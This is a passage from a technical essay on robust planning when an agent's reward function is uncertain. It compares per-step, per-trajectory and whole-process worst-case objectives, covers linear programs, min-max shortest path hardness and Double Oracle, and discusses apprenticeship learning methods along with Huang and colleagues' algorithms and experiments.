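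In a deterministic world, the agent can fix its actions in advance and needs no memory to carry them out, but the planner still has to track z while it searches. Suppose two partial routes reach the same cell, one with returns (6, 0) and the other with (3, 3). If the rest of the route adds (0, 6), the first is better, with a worst return of 6 instead of 3. If the rest adds nothing, the second is better. The planner therefore has to keep both, but it can discard a third route that arrives with (2, 3), since (3, 3) is at least as good under each candidate.

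Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent whose policy depends on its past rewards must keep receiving them after deployment, even if it has stopped learning. Earlier work had overlooked this practical problem. An agent with a set of candidate rewards doesn't need to observe the true reward, because it can apply the candidates to the states it passes through. However, it still needs to observe the features that the candidates use. If these come from equipment that is only available during training, such as motion capture or thermal cameras, the agent can no longer compute z after deployment.

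Replacing the unseen rewards with averages doesn't solve this. In an extension of the junction example, the agent has a model that predicts average rewards, so it records (2, 2) for the first step whatever happened. It then chooses wrongly half the time and gets 2 on average, when another route would have given it (3, 3) every time. An agent that won't be able to see its past rewards should therefore plan for this from the beginning, instead of reusing a policy that relies on seeing them.

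### Randomising never helps

The worst return of a trajectory, f(ξ) = min_r G(ξ; r), is a fixed number that doesn't depend on the policy. The objective is therefore linear in the probabilities of the trajectories:

E_π[ f(ξ) ] = Σ_ξ Pr_π(ξ) f(ξ)

With a fixed number of steps, following a randomised policy is equivalent to picking a deterministic policy at random before the start and following it throughout. These deterministic policies may depend on the history. The randomised policy's value is the average of their values, so the best of them does at least as well. An agent that plans for the worst reward of each trajectory can therefore ignore randomised policies, but it must still consider policies with memory.

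An example from Kim, Suh and colleagues shows how different the per-trajectory minimum is from the whole-process minimum. Three actions lead to different pairs of returns, and the pairs (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9) fit the example's figures. A policy's score is the logarithm of the product of its two returns. If each run is scored separately, the middle action is best, with a product of 16, compared with 9 for each of the other two. If the average returns are scored instead, a coin flip between the two outer actions is best, with a product of 25.

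The pattern is the same when the minimum replaces the product. The middle action guarantees 4. The coin flip has average returns of (5, 5), so its whole-process value is 5, but the worst return for each run is 1 because the adversary chooses the reward after the run ends, when it can see how the agent's coin landed.

### When it equals the whole-process minimum

For any policy, the average of the worst returns is at most the worst of the average returns. The gap between them has a simple form. Let r* be the reward that the whole-process adversary picks against policy π. Then

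min_r J(π, r) − E_π[ min_r G(ξ; r) ] = E_π[ G(ξ; r*) − min_r G(ξ; r) ]

The difference inside the last expectation is never negative, so π has the same value under both objectives exactly when r* is a worst reward for every trajectory π can produce. If the transitions, the starting state and the policy are all deterministic, π can produce only one trajectory, so the gap is zero.

The two objectives can agree even when transitions are random. Suppose that v on route C gave a reward of 12 under r₁ and 0 under r₂. Then r₂ would be the worst reward wherever the agent ended up, and the route's value would be 0 under both objectives. In the original example, the worst reward depends on where the agent ends up, and the two values differ by 12.

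The two objectives can still disagree in a deterministic world if the agent can randomise. If route C gives the agent a choice of two doors instead of a lottery, one leading to u and the other to v, then going through either door for certain is worth 0 under both objectives. Flipping a coin between the doors is worth 12 under the whole-process minimum but still 0 under the per-trajectory minimum, so the coin flip is best under the first objective and route A is best under the second.

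Huang and colleagues' criticism of excess pessimism therefore applies to the trajectory-wide version only where chance or randomisation plays a part. The 2017 robot plans single trajectories, and for these the trajectory formula and the whole-process minimum are the same. Huang and colleagues' own method does involve randomisation, because it outputs a weighted mixture of policies that are each optimal for some reward, so the two methods can disagree even in a deterministic world.

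### A linear program for a different problem

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest solving the trajectory-wide problem with the linear program from *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008). That program searches over occupancy measures for a policy whose expected return beats an expert's by as much as possible under the least favourable of several basic rewards. Without the expert, it maximises the lowest expected return across those rewards, which is the whole-process minimum.

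The program mixes routes whenever mixing raises the guarantee. Syed and colleagues prove that any policy that randomly picks one of several stationary policies at the start has the same occupancy measure as some single stationary policy. With the three actions above, the program would mix the outer two for a guarantee of 5, whereas the trajectory formula picks the middle one.

The program still gives an upper limit on what any single trajectory can guarantee, and there are two ways to get an exact answer. In a deterministic world with a separate copy of each state for every time step, the planner can require every entry of the occupancy measure to be 0 or 1, which leaves only single paths. The linear program then becomes an integer program, which is much harder to solve. Alternatively, the planner can solve the linear program over the enlarged states (s, z, t), where the per-trajectory objective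 is linear in the occupancy measure. This gives the correct answer, but the program may be enormous.

This may help explain why the trajectory-wide planner did worse in the Lavaland comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspected a shortage of samples. Another possibility is that the planner chose randomly between routes that were each bad under some sample, if the comparison used the linear program. The appendix recommends that program but doesn't say whether the comparison used it.

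### How hard it is to find the best path

Operations researchers have studied the deterministic problem for decades as min-max shortest path. The planner has a graph and K cost scenarios, each giving every edge a cost, and wants the path whose highest total cost across the scenarios is as low as possible. If we treat costs as negative rewards, this is the 2017 trajectory formula.

The problem is easy with one scenario but NP-hard with two, a hardness result that *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) credits to Kouvelis and Yu. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would therefore yield one for thousands of other problems that have no known polynomial-time algorithm. *Fault-Tolerant Shortest Paths* (2013) notes that the problem remains NP-hard in layered graphs, where each edge leads from one layer to the next. A deterministic MDP with a fixed number of steps has this form.

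We can see the difficulty in a corridor with five pairs of doors, worth 7, 6, 5, 4 and 2. At each pair, the left door gives that reward under r₁ and nothing under r₂, and the right door does the reverse. The returns of any path under r₁ and r₂ add up to 24, so no path can guarantee more than 12. Going left at 7 and 5 and right at the others guarantees 12. In general, a path can guarantee half the total exactly when the numbers divide into two groups with equal sums, and deciding whether they do is NP-hard. An agent that cares about average returns can avoid this problem by flipping a coin at every pair of doors, which gives it 12 on average under both candidates.

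For two candidates, the corridor is hard only if the numbers have many digits. With small whole numbers, few vectors z are possible, so the enlarged MDP is manageable. Rounding large numbers gives approximate solutions in the same way. *On Scenario Aggregation to Approximate Robust Optimization Problems* (2016) cites a scheme that, for a fixed number of scenarios, finds a path within any chosen percentage of the best, though its running time grows exponentially with the number of scenarios.

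*On the approximability of minmax (regret) network optimization problems* (2008) shows that when the number of scenarios K can grow without limit, no efficient algorithm can always get within a factor of (log K)^(1−δ) of the best path, for any δ > 0. As *Robust two-stage combinatorial optimization problems under convex uncertainty* (2019) spells out, this result assumes that some problems in NP can't be solved in time n^(polylog n), which is only slightly more than polynomial.

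A planner can average the costs over the scenarios and take the path with the lowest average, which is at most K times worse than the best. Bamas, Li and Rohwedder (2025), in *Randomized Rounding over Dynamic Programs*, do much better when there are many scenarios. For a graph with n vertices, their algorithm gets within a factor of roughly n^δ in polynomial time for any fixed δ > 0, and within a power of log n if it may run somewhat longer. They also say that storing the extra constraints inside a dynamic program is realistic for a constant or logarithmic number of them, but leads to an exponential blow-up for a polynomial number. The same limit applies to the vector z.

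These factors apply to costs that are never negative. If rewards can be positive or negative, the agent's best guarantee may be close to zero, and then knowing that a plan is within a factor of two of it is of little use. The agent can add a constant to every step to remove the negative numbers. This doesn't change the best path when all paths have the same length, but the factor then applies to the shifted totals instead of the original ones.

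### One outcome or the average of many

Multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent has several rewards to collect at once, has its own names for these objectives. Treat each candidate reward as an objective and let the utility of a list of returns be its lowest entry. The per-trajectory minimum is then the expected scalarised return (ESR), which applies the utility to each run and averages afterwards. The whole-process minimum is the scalarised expected return (SER), which averages first. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, compare both with a third criterion, returns of scalarised rewards, which applies the utility at every step. They give an example of when each is appropriate:

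| Minimum taken | Multi-objective name | Example from Mertens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Per step | Returns of scalarised rewards | Injuries from a car's collisions, which depend on the force of each impact |
| Per trajectory | Expected scalarised return | One patient who goes through a treatment once |
| Whole process | Scalarised expected return | A company that processes large numbers of videos a day |

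This distinction can change which policy is better. In an example from *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), one policy has an average return 1.5 times as high as another's on both objectives, but it scores zero on every run. It is the better choice only for someone who cares about the long-run average rather than each run.

Mertens and colleagues also ran a small experiment with three employees who share three toxic tasks over 30 days. Each person's exposure is a separate objective, and the long-term utility is the sum of an S-shaped function of each person's total exposure. The agent trained for ESR rotated the tasks so that everyone stayed near the monthly threshold, though exposure sometimes exceeded the daily limit. The agent trained for SER protected the two more skilled employees at the expense of the third. The two agents used different learning algorithms,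 which may explain part of the difference, and each was trained with only three random seeds.

The patient example doesn't show that every agent that acts only once should use the per-trajectory minimum. The patient's objectives, such as a cure and few side effects, all matter at the same time, but when the reward is uncertain, only one candidate is true, and it was already true before the run began.

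Suppose we add a route D that yields 24 or 0 with equal probability, and that r₁ and r₂ both assign 24 to the same outcome. C and D are then the same gamble whether r₁ or r₂ is true, so an agent that cares only about its true return has no reason to prefer one to the other, however many times it acts. Yet taking the minimum for each trajectory gives D a value of 12 and C a value of 0.

This difference makes sense if r₁ and r₂ describe two people who are both affected by the result. Route C always leaves one of them with nothing, whereas D gives both 24 half the time. It also makes sense if the reward can depend on the random outcome, for example because a client decides only afterwards what counts as success.

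If there is one true reward and the agent dislikes gambling, it can express that dislike more directly by applying a risk-averse utility, such as the square root, to the return of each run, averaging over chance, and then taking the lowest average across the candidate rewards. Routes C and D then both score ½√24, or about 2.4, and the agent takes route A, which scores √10, or about 3.2.

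## Taking one worst reward for the whole decision process

If only one reward function is true, and it was true before the agent set out, then routes C and D are the same gamble. The whole-process minimum gives them the same value, because it averages over chance first and takes the minimum afterwards:

max_π min_r J(π, r)

C and D both average 12 under r₁ and 12 under r₂, so each is worth 12.

The three original routes come out as follows:

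| Route | Average return under r₁ | Average return under r₂ | Worst average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The agent takes route C, which is worth nothing under the other two objectives. Whichever candidate is true, the agent gets 12 on average, but half of its runs still end with nothing. The whole-process minimum protects the agent against not knowing the reward, but not against bad luck.

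An agent that averages over r₁ and r₂ with equal weight also takes route C, but it doesn't always agree with the maxmin agent. If u were worth 30 under r₁ and v were worth 16 under r₂, route C would average 15 under r₁ and 8 under r₂. The averaging agent would value route C at 11.5 and still take it, while the maxmin agent would value it at 8 and switch to route A, which guarantees 10.

### Why memory doesn't help

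A policy's average return depends on the policy only through its occupancy measure μ, so the problem is

max_μ min_r Σ μ(s,a) r(s,a)

where μ ranges over the polytope that the flow constraints define. Every point of this polytope belongs to some stationary policy, so for any policy with memory there is a stationary one with the same average return under every reward, and therefore with the same worst case. Grand-Clément proves in this way that an optimal stationary policy exists for any closed and bounded R. The set doesn't have to be rectangular or even convex.

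In the junction example, remembering the first pair of rewards doubled the per-trajectory value. With the whole-process minimum, remembering and flipping a coin both average 4 under each candidate, so both policies are worth 4.

The proof assumes that the agent doesn't observe its rewards. Also, the occupancy measure depends on the starting state, so the best policy may depend on it too.

### When the agent has to randomise

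Stationary policies are enough, but deterministic ones may not be. Take again Grand-Clément's example with one state and two actions, where r₁ pays 1 only for the first action and r₂ only for the second. If the agent takes the first action with probability x, its worst average return is

min{x, 1 − x} / (1 − γ)

This is highest at x = ½. With γ = 0.9, the coin flip guarantees 5, and always taking the same action guarantees 0.

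Grand-Clément points out that randomising delegates part of the decision to a random number generator, which may be hard to explain to practitioners when, for instance, the actions are medical treatments. Sometimes the agent can vary its actions over time instead. If it alternates between the two actions, it gets about 5.26 under one candidate and 4.74 under the other, so its worst case is only about 0.26 below the guarantee. For any γ of at least ½, some fixed schedule splits the discounted total exactly in half. This works only because the agent returns to the same state many times. An agent that visits the state once has to randomise to get the guarantee.

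With K candidate rewards, there is always an optimal stationary policy that randomises in at most K − 1 of the states it visits, so with two candidates the agent needs to randomise in at most one state. This follows from counting the constraints that meet at a corner of the linear program given below.

Suppose, for example, that the pairs in the corridor of doors are worth 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3. The total is 25, so no fixed path can guarantee more than 12. An agent that goes left at 7 and 4, right at 6 and 5, and flips a coin at 3 averages 12.5 under both candidates. Finding such a policy takes only polynomial time.

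### Letting the adversary commit first

So far the agent has chosen its policy first, and the adversary has answered with a reward. If R is convex (it contains every mixture of its members), closed and bounded, the order makes no difference:

max_π min_r J(π, r) = min_r max_π J(π, r)

Grand-Clément's proof is short because the return is linear in both μ and r, so the classical minimax theorem for two-player zero-sum games applies. The adversary gains nothing from seeing the policy before choosing the reward. R also contains a least favourable reward r*, and an agent that knew r* and planned for it would earn the maxmin value.

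The order can matter when the set of rewards is finite, because a finite set isn't convex. In the two-action example, the agent gets 1 per step if the adversary first openly commits to r₁ or r₂, but can guarantee only ½ if it commits first itself. Adding all the mixtures of r₁ and r₂ removes this gap, because the adversary can then commit to the equal mixture, under which both actions give ½. The agent's own problem doesn't change, because a policy's return under a mixture lies between its returns under r₁ and r₂, so one of those two is still the worst case. A planner can therefore always replace R with the set of its mixtures without changing the guarantee, but replacing R with its rectangular hull can lower it.

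If an agent is unsure which reward in R is correct, its mean reward function is a mixture of those rewards, weighted by its beliefs. The maxmin value is therefore what a Bayesian agent would expect to earn if it had the least favourable beliefs over R.

Finding r* and then running an ordinary planner on it isn't enough, because the planner can return any policy that is optimal for r*. In the two-action example, r* is the equal mixture and every policy is optimal for it, so the planner might return "always take the first action", which guarantees nothing. The agent needs an optimal policy for r* that earns at least as much under every other reward in R as it does under r*.

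### The linear program

For a finite set R = {r₁, …, r_K}, Grand-Clément writes the whole problem as one linear program. The unknowns are the occupancy measure μ and a number t:

maximise t

subject to

t ≤ Σ μ(s,a) rᵢ(s,a) for i = 1, …, K

Σₐ μ(s′,a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) μ(s,a) for every state s′

μ(s,a) ≥ 0 for every s and a

The first group of constraints keeps t at or below the return under every candidate reward, so the largest possible t is the best return that a policy can guarantee across the candidates. The other constraints ensure that some policy produces μ. A 50 × 50 grid with four actions and ten candidate rewards gives 10,001 unknowns and 2,510 constraints, not counting the non-negativity conditions. This is a small problem for modern software.

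Let a, b and c be the probabilities of taking routes A, B and C, so a + b + c = 1. Both candidates give the same constraint, t ≤ 10a + 6b + 12c. The solution is c = 1 and t = 12.

If R is a polytope, it contains infinitely many rewards, but the problem is still a linear program. Suppose the evidence is a list of inequalities on the weights, written together as Cw ≥ b. For a given policy, the adversary solves a small linear program of its own, and this has a dual with the same value:

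min { w·Ψ(π) : Cw ≥ b } = max { b·y : Cᵀy = Ψ(π), y ≥ 0 }

The right-hand side is a maximum, so it combines with the agent's maximum over policies into one linear program. Each entry of the vector y is the number of times the agent uses one piece of evidence to prove its guarantee. Suppose the agent knows that no cell has a negative reward, that cells x and y are worth at least 10 together, and that cells u and v are worth at least 24 together. Route A visits x and y once each, so the agent uses the first bound once and is guaranteed at least 10. Route C makes half a visit to u and half a visit to v on average, so the agent uses the second bound 0.5 times and is guaranteed at least 12. The evidence about u and v did not help under the per-trajectory minimum.

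Grand-Clément extends the same step to sets with finitely many convex constraints, which give a convex program under mild conditions.

All of this requires knowing the transition probabilities. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) starts from the same linear program, with several objectives in place of several candidate rewards, and aims to solve it without those probabilities. For any fixed weights on the K rewards, the dual reduces to ordinary planning with the weighted sum of the rewards, which an agent can learn to do by trial and error. The remaining task is to find the weights that make the best achievable return lowest.

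### Alternating best replies

The linear program can be slow on large maps, and it doesn't use the fast planning methods for a known reward. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, found a way to use them. Their robot has to cross a building while an opponent watches with sensors. The robot knows where the opponent could put the sensors but can't detect them. Each placement assigns a cost to every cell the sensors cover, so the possible placements correspond to R, with costs instead of rewards.

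They treat the problem as a matrix game. Each row is a deterministic policy, each column is a possible cost function, and each entry is the average cost of that policy under that cost function. The matrix has far too many rows to write down. But if the opponent's mixture of columns is fixed, finding the best row is an ordinary planning problem. Their Double Oracle algorithm relies on this. In terms of rewards, it works as follows:

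1. Keep a short list of policies for the agent and a short list of rewards for the adversary.
2. Solve the small game between the two lists, which gives a mixture of policies and a mixture of rewards.
3. Find the best of all policies against the mixture of rewards, and add it to the agent's list.
4. Find the worst of all rewards in R for the mixture of policies, and add it to the adversary's list.
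5. Repeat until neither list grows.

Every round also gives a lower and an upper bound on the best return the agent can guarantee. The agent's current mixture guarantees what it earns under the reward found in step 4, and no policy can guarantee more than the best reply in step 3 earns. The planner can stop once the two bounds are close enough.

In the two-action example, suppose the lists start with the first action and r₁. The returns per step are then:

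| Round | Agent's list | Adversary's list | Guaranteed so far | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first action | r₁ | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | first action | r₁, r₂ | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | both actions | r₁, r₂ | ½ | ½ |

In the worst case, the lists grow until they contain the whole matrix, and then the algorithm is slower than solving the game directly. McMahan and colleagues expected this to be rare, since a good plan never involves most of the possible paths, such as those with loops. Their timings on a map of a university building support this:

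| Grid | Sensor placements | Direct linear program | Double Oracle | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 × 45 | 32 | 56.8 s | 1.9 s | 15 |
| 54 × 45 | 328 | 104.2 s | 8.4 s | 47 |
| 135 × 113 | 92 | 8,713 s | 18.3 s | 30 |

The gap in the last row is partly due to the linear programming software running low on memory. A simpler version of the algorithm starts with every column and adds only policies. It is practical for a few dozen placements but not when the opponent places two sensors among 100 locations, which gives 4,950 columns.

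Another observation by McMahan and colleagues helps explain why the per-step minimum is so pessimistic. If the adversary draws a reward function at random before the start and keeps it, the agent does exactly as well on average as if the adversary drew a new one from the same distribution at every step. Changing the reward therefore does no harm in itself. On route A, an adversary who picks r₁ or r₂ by a fair coin flip at each cell still leaves the agent with 10 on average. The total drops to 0 only when the adversary can choose the worse reward for each cell.

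In another of their examples, three judges score a welding robot on speed, power consumption and precision, and any of them can eliminate it. The proposed policy maximises the lowest of the three scores. This suits judges who look at average performance over many welds. If the judges watch only one weld, a policy that randomly favours one criterion each time could have good averages on all three and still get the robot eliminated every time, so the per-trajectory minimum would fit better.

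### Doing at least as well as an expert

Apprenticeship learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's behaviour without knowing the reward, leads to nearly the same game. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, look for the policy that solves

max_π min_w [ w·Ψ(π) − w·Ψ(π_E) ]

where π_E is the expert's policy and the weights w are non-negative and add up to 1. The adversary tries to make the agent look bad compared with the expert, so a reward that is bad for both of them doesn't help it.

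Huang and colleagues use their two-route example to separate this goal from their own. The expert takes the top route:

| Route | Under w₁ | Under w₂ | Minus expert, w₁ | Minus expert, w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 100 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 90 | 90 | −10 | +20 |

The maxmin agent takes the bottom route because its worst return is higher. The apprentice stays on the top route because its worst result relative to the expert is 0, compared with −10 for the bottom route. Mixing the routes doesn't change either choice.

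I don't think the example shows that one objective is better than the other. A company that needs at least 80 to stay in business should want the bottom route, while a company that now employs the expert and wants to be sure that a machine will never do worse than the expert should want the top route.

Syed and Schapire's method subtracts the expert's return, but its agent can still do better than the expert because the method uses the sign of each feature. For instance, it can treat collisions as bad without specifying how bad they are. An earlier method, by Abbeel and Ng, copies the expert by looking for a policy whose feature expectations match the expert's, so the apprentice performs close to the expert's level even when the expert is poor.

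Their algorithm keeps one weight per feature. In every round, the agent finds the best policy for the current weights. The algorithm then lowers the weights of features on which this policy does well compared with the expert, and raises the weights of those on which it does badly. At the end, the agent picks one of these policies at random and follows it throughout. The number of rounds needed to come within a given distance of the optimum grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

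They tested it in a driving simulator with a three-lane highway and features for speed, collisions and leaving the road:

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method, from the fast expert | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method, from the fast expert | fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
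| Abbeel and Ng's method, from the bad expert | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method, from the bad expert | medium | 0 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method, no expert | medium | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, Syed and Schapire set the expert's feature expectations to zero. This leaves the plain whole-process minimum, which produced a sensible driver without any demonstrations. It worked because the signs of the features are themselves evidence about the reward. If the agent didn't know the signs, R would also contain the exact opposite of every reward in it, and no policy could guarantee more than zero. The agent would then have to learn from an expert what is good and what is bad.

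A year later, Syed and colleagues replaced the rounds of reweighting with their linear program, which was up to about 100 times faster in their experiments.

### When only an expert defines the reward set

Syed and Schapire's adversary has only as many basic choices as there are features. Huang and colleagues face a larger problem, because their R contains every weight vector under which the expert is within ε of optimal. They write the maxmin problem as

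maximise z

subject to z ≤ w·Ψ for every w in R, where Ψ is the feature expectation vector of some policy

The first obstacle is that there are infinitely many constraints, one for each weight vector. The second is that the set of possible feature expectations is hard to describe directly, because there are so many policies. A 50 × 50 grid with four actions has 4²⁵⁰⁰ deterministic policies, a number with about 1,500 digits.

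Their solution uses separation oracles. A separation oracle for a convex set takes a point and either confirms that it lies in the set or returns a linear inequality that every member of the set satisfies and the point violates. The ellipsoid method can optimise over the set using only this oracle. It keeps an ellipsoid that must contain the solution and queries the oracle at the ellipsoid's centre. If the centre lies outside the set, the violated inequality rules out at least half of the ellipsoid, and the method draws a smaller ellipsoid around the rest. After a polynomial number of rounds, the remaining volume is small enough for the method to stop.

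Huang and colleagues build each oracle from an ordinary MDP solver:

- **For rewards.** Testing whether weights w′ fit the expert's behaviour takes one call to the solver. If w′ fails, the oracle returns the constraint that the expert must come within ε of the policy that the solver found.
- **For policies.** Maximising w·Ψ over all policies is the same as solving the MDP with reward weights w. By a classical theorem, anyone who can maximise every linear function over a polytope in polynomial time can also build a separation oracle for it.
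- **For the whole problem.** Given a pair (Ψ, z), the oracle first checks that some policy achieves Ψ. It then finds the worst weights in R for Ψ, and it rejects the pair if z is higher than the return under those weights.

Once the ellipsoid method has found the best Ψ, the agent still needs a policy that achieves it. To confirm that Ψ is achievable, the policy oracle has already solved the MDP for a polynomial number of weight vectors, and Ψ is always a weighted average of the feature expectations of the policies it found. A small linear program finds the weights, which the agent uses as probabilities for picking one of those policies at the start. This proves that the whole-process problem can be solved in polynomial time whenever the agent has an exact MDP solver that runs in polynomial time.

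When the transition probabilities of the expert's environment are written out, a planner can avoid the oracles altogether. The expert is within ε of optimal under w exactly when some vector v, with one entry per state, satisfies

v(s) ≥ w·φ(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) for every s and a

Σ p₀(s) v(s) ≤ w·Ψ(π_E) + ε

Any v that satisfies the first line is at least as high as the best achievable value in every state, so the second line can hold only if the expert comes within ε of the best. For a 10 × 10 demonstration grid with four actions, the two lines give 401 linear inequalities in w and v. With the limits on the weights, these inequalities describe R completely, and the duality step above turns the problem into one linear program. The oracles are more useful when the agent has a solver but no written model, such as when it learns by trial and error.

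### A faster method with random noise

The exact algorithm runs the ellipsoid method inside the ellipsoid method, and Huang and colleagues consider it too slow for practice. Their second algorithm, based on a method from online learning called follow-the-perturbed-leader, lets the agent and the adversary play the game over and over. In round t:

1. The agent adds up all the weight vectors that the adversary has chosen so far, adds random noise, and finds the best policy for the total.
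2. The adversary adds up the feature expectations of the agent's policies so far, adds random noise, and picks the weights in R that are worst for the total.

Each entry of the noise is drawn uniformly between 0 and k√T, where k is the number of features. The noise is needed because a player who responds to the totals alone is predictable and can end up one step behind the opponent in every round. After T rounds, the agent picks one of its T policies at random and follows it throughout.

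The noise ensures that each player does almost as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight. Write Ψₜ and wₜ for the choices in round t. Then, except with a small probability,

Σₜ wₜ·Ψₜ ≥ max_Ψ Σₜ wₜ·Ψ − B

Σₜ wₜ·Ψₜ ≤ min_w Σₜ w·Ψₜ + B

with B = k²√T (3 + 2√ln(1/ξ)). The maximum in the first line is at least T times the maxmin value, because an agent that plays the maxmin policy in every round gets at least the maxmin value each time. Chaining the two lines together and dividing by T shows that the final mixture's guarantee falls short of the best possible guarantee by at most

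k² (6 + 4√ln(1/ξ)) / √T

This holds with probability at least 1 − 2ξ, where ξ, between 0 and ½, is the risk of failure the planner accepts for each of the two inequalities. A smaller ξ makes the bound more reliable but looser. Halving the error takes four times as many rounds.

The bound is very loose. With five features, ξ = 0.05 and 5,000 rounds, it is about 4.6. It may also be too optimistic, because the proof assumes that the entries of Ψ add up to at most k. Each feature is at most 1 at every step, but its discounted total can reach 1/(1−γ). The assumption is therefore guaranteed to hold only if Ψ is first multiplied by 1 − γ, and the bound in the original units is then 1/(1−γ) times larger. In their gridworld, where γ = 0.95, that makes it 20 times larger. The algorithm does much better than the bound suggests. On a 50 × 50 grid with 25 features, it appeared to converge after 325 rounds,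 which took just under an hour on an ordinary desktop computer.

Huang and colleagues couldn't use Syed and Schapire's multiplicative weights method because it keeps a separate weight for each of the adversary's basic choices. Here those choices are the corners of a polytope, which can have exponentially many.

They also cover solvers that are only approximately right. With such a solver, the test for consistent rewards can accept two nearby weight vectors and reject the one halfway between them, so the accepted vectors no longer form a convex set. They fix this by multiplying every accepted vector by ε/(ε+η), where η is the solver's error, which is enough to bring it back into the true R. The tolerance for the expert's mistakes, ε, must be positive, because at ε = 0 the factor is zero.

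Liu and colleagues use another kind of approximation for their proxy-based reward set. They train a classifier to estimate how the current policy's occupancy measure compares with the reference policy's. They use this estimate to calculate the worst-case reward, improve the policy against that reward, and repeat. Their guarantee is weaker than Huang and colleagues' because it only ensures that the process approaches a point where small changes to the policy no longer help. The whole-process objective can have misleading flat spots and local peaks as a function of the policy's parameters, although it has none as a function of the occupancy measure.

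### Experiments with unknown terrain and unknown blocks

Huang and colleagues tested the noisy algorithm in gridworlds similar to Lavaland. An expert crosses a 10 × 10 grid to reach a target worth 10. The grid has four types of terrain in equal shares, each with a reward between −0.5 and 0. The agent then must cross a 50 × 50 grid in which a fifth type of terrain, unknown to the expert, covers 20% of the cells. With the tolerance ε set to 0.5, the researchers ran the algorithm for 5,000 rounds and mixed the policies from the last 2,500.

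Over 100 runs, the maxmin agent never entered the fifth terrain and spent about the same share of time on each familiar terrain as the expert did. The baseline agent knew the true rewards of the four familiar terrains but gave the fifth a random reward between −1 and 0, and often walked across the fifth terrain. In a second version, the agent moved in a random direction 10% of the time. The maxmin agent then kept further away from the fifth terrain. It occasionally slipped onto that terrain, but much less often than the baseline did.

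These results support planning for the worst case, but they don't show that the whole-process minimum is better than the alternatives. Huang and colleagues didn't test the other two minimums, and the fifth terrain could hardly have revealed a difference. It never appears in the expert's grid, so the demonstration doesn't constrain its weight, which can be anything from −1 to 1 whatever the other weights are. All three minimums would therefore use −1. They could differ only in the weights they use for the four familiar terrains, because the expert's behaviour limits which combinations of those weights are possible. A better test would need two unfamiliar terrains with related rewards, or a gamble like route C.

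The second experiment was the pole-balancing task with the blue and yellow blocks, a modified version of the standard cartpole task. The agent got a reward of 1 for every step it survived. Each step at the blue block was worth −2 and each step at the yellow one +2, but the agent knew neither value. Because the positions are continuous, the experiment used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that was not guaranteed to find the best policy in each round.

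With only the blue-block expert, the agent stayed in a narrow range slightly right of the centre. This was safe, but it kept the agent away from the yellow block, where it would have earned three times the reward per step.

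## How much pessimism each choice adds

A policy's value depends on when the adversary picks the reward, and the three values always come in the same order. If R contains the true reward r°, then for every policy π

E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ min_r r(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ E_π[ min_r Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ min_r E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ J(π, r°)

From left to right, these are the per-step value, the per-trajectory value, the whole-process value and the true value. The proof has three parts:

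- Take any trajectory and any one reward r in R. At every step, the lowest available reward is at most r(sₜ, aₜ), so the sum of the lowest rewards is at most the return G(ξ; r). This is true for every r, including the one with the lowest return. Averaging over trajectories gives the first inequality.
- The worst return of a trajectory is at most G(ξ; r) for every r. Its average is therefore at most J(π, r) for every r, including the worst one.
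- The lowest J(π, r) over R can't be higher than J(π, r°), because r° is in R.

The order holds for any policy π, including those that randomise or remember the past. If the true reward is not in R, the last inequality can fail, but the other two still hold.

Each inequality can be an equality, for a different reason:

- The per-step and per-trajectory values are equal when, on every trajectory that π can produce, some single reward in R is the lowest at every step. It can be a different reward on each trajectory.
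- The per-trajectory and whole-process values are equal when one reward is the worst for all of those trajectories.
- The whole-process value equals the true value when no reward in R is worse for π than the true one.

In the running example, the three routes have these values:

| Route | Per step | Per trajectory | Whole process | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
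| C | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Route chosen | B | A | C | |

The true average is the same under r₁ and r₂. Each objective leads to a different choice, and the agents earn 6, 10 and 12 on average.

The order applies to the values of one policy, so a less pessimistic agent can still earn less. Suppose the only routes are A and a new one, E, which has one cell worth 3 under r₁ and 30 under r₂. An agent that takes the minimum at each step values A at 0 and E at 3, so it takes E. Under the other two objectives, A is worth 10 and E is worth 3, so the agent takes A. If r₂ is true, the more pessimistic agent gets 30 and the others get 10.

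### Penalties for an ellipsoid of rewards

For some reward sets we can calculate exactly how much each objective subtracts. Suppose the agent has a best guess ŵ of the weights, and R contains every weight vector close to it:

R = { w : (w − ŵ)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ (w − ŵ) ≤ β² }

This is an ellipsoid. The matrix Λ sets its shape, with longer axes in directions where the agent is less sure, and β sets its size. For example, the region of highest probability under a normal posterior with covariance Λ has this form.

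Let x be any vector of feature totals. Every w in R can be written as ŵ + βΛ^½u for some vector u of length at most 1, so

w·x = ŵ·x + β u·(Λ^½x)

The adversary makes this as low as possible by pointing u directly away from Λ^½x. The result is

min_w w·x = ŵ·x − β‖x‖, where ‖x‖ = √(xᵀΛx)

The three objectives apply this formula to different vectors. The per-step minimum applies it to the features of each state, the per-trajectory minimum to the feature totals of each run, and the whole-process minimum to the feature expectations:

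| Minimum taken | Amount subtracted from the best guess ŵ·Ψ(π) |
|---|---|
| Per step | β E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ ‖φ(sₜ)‖ ] |
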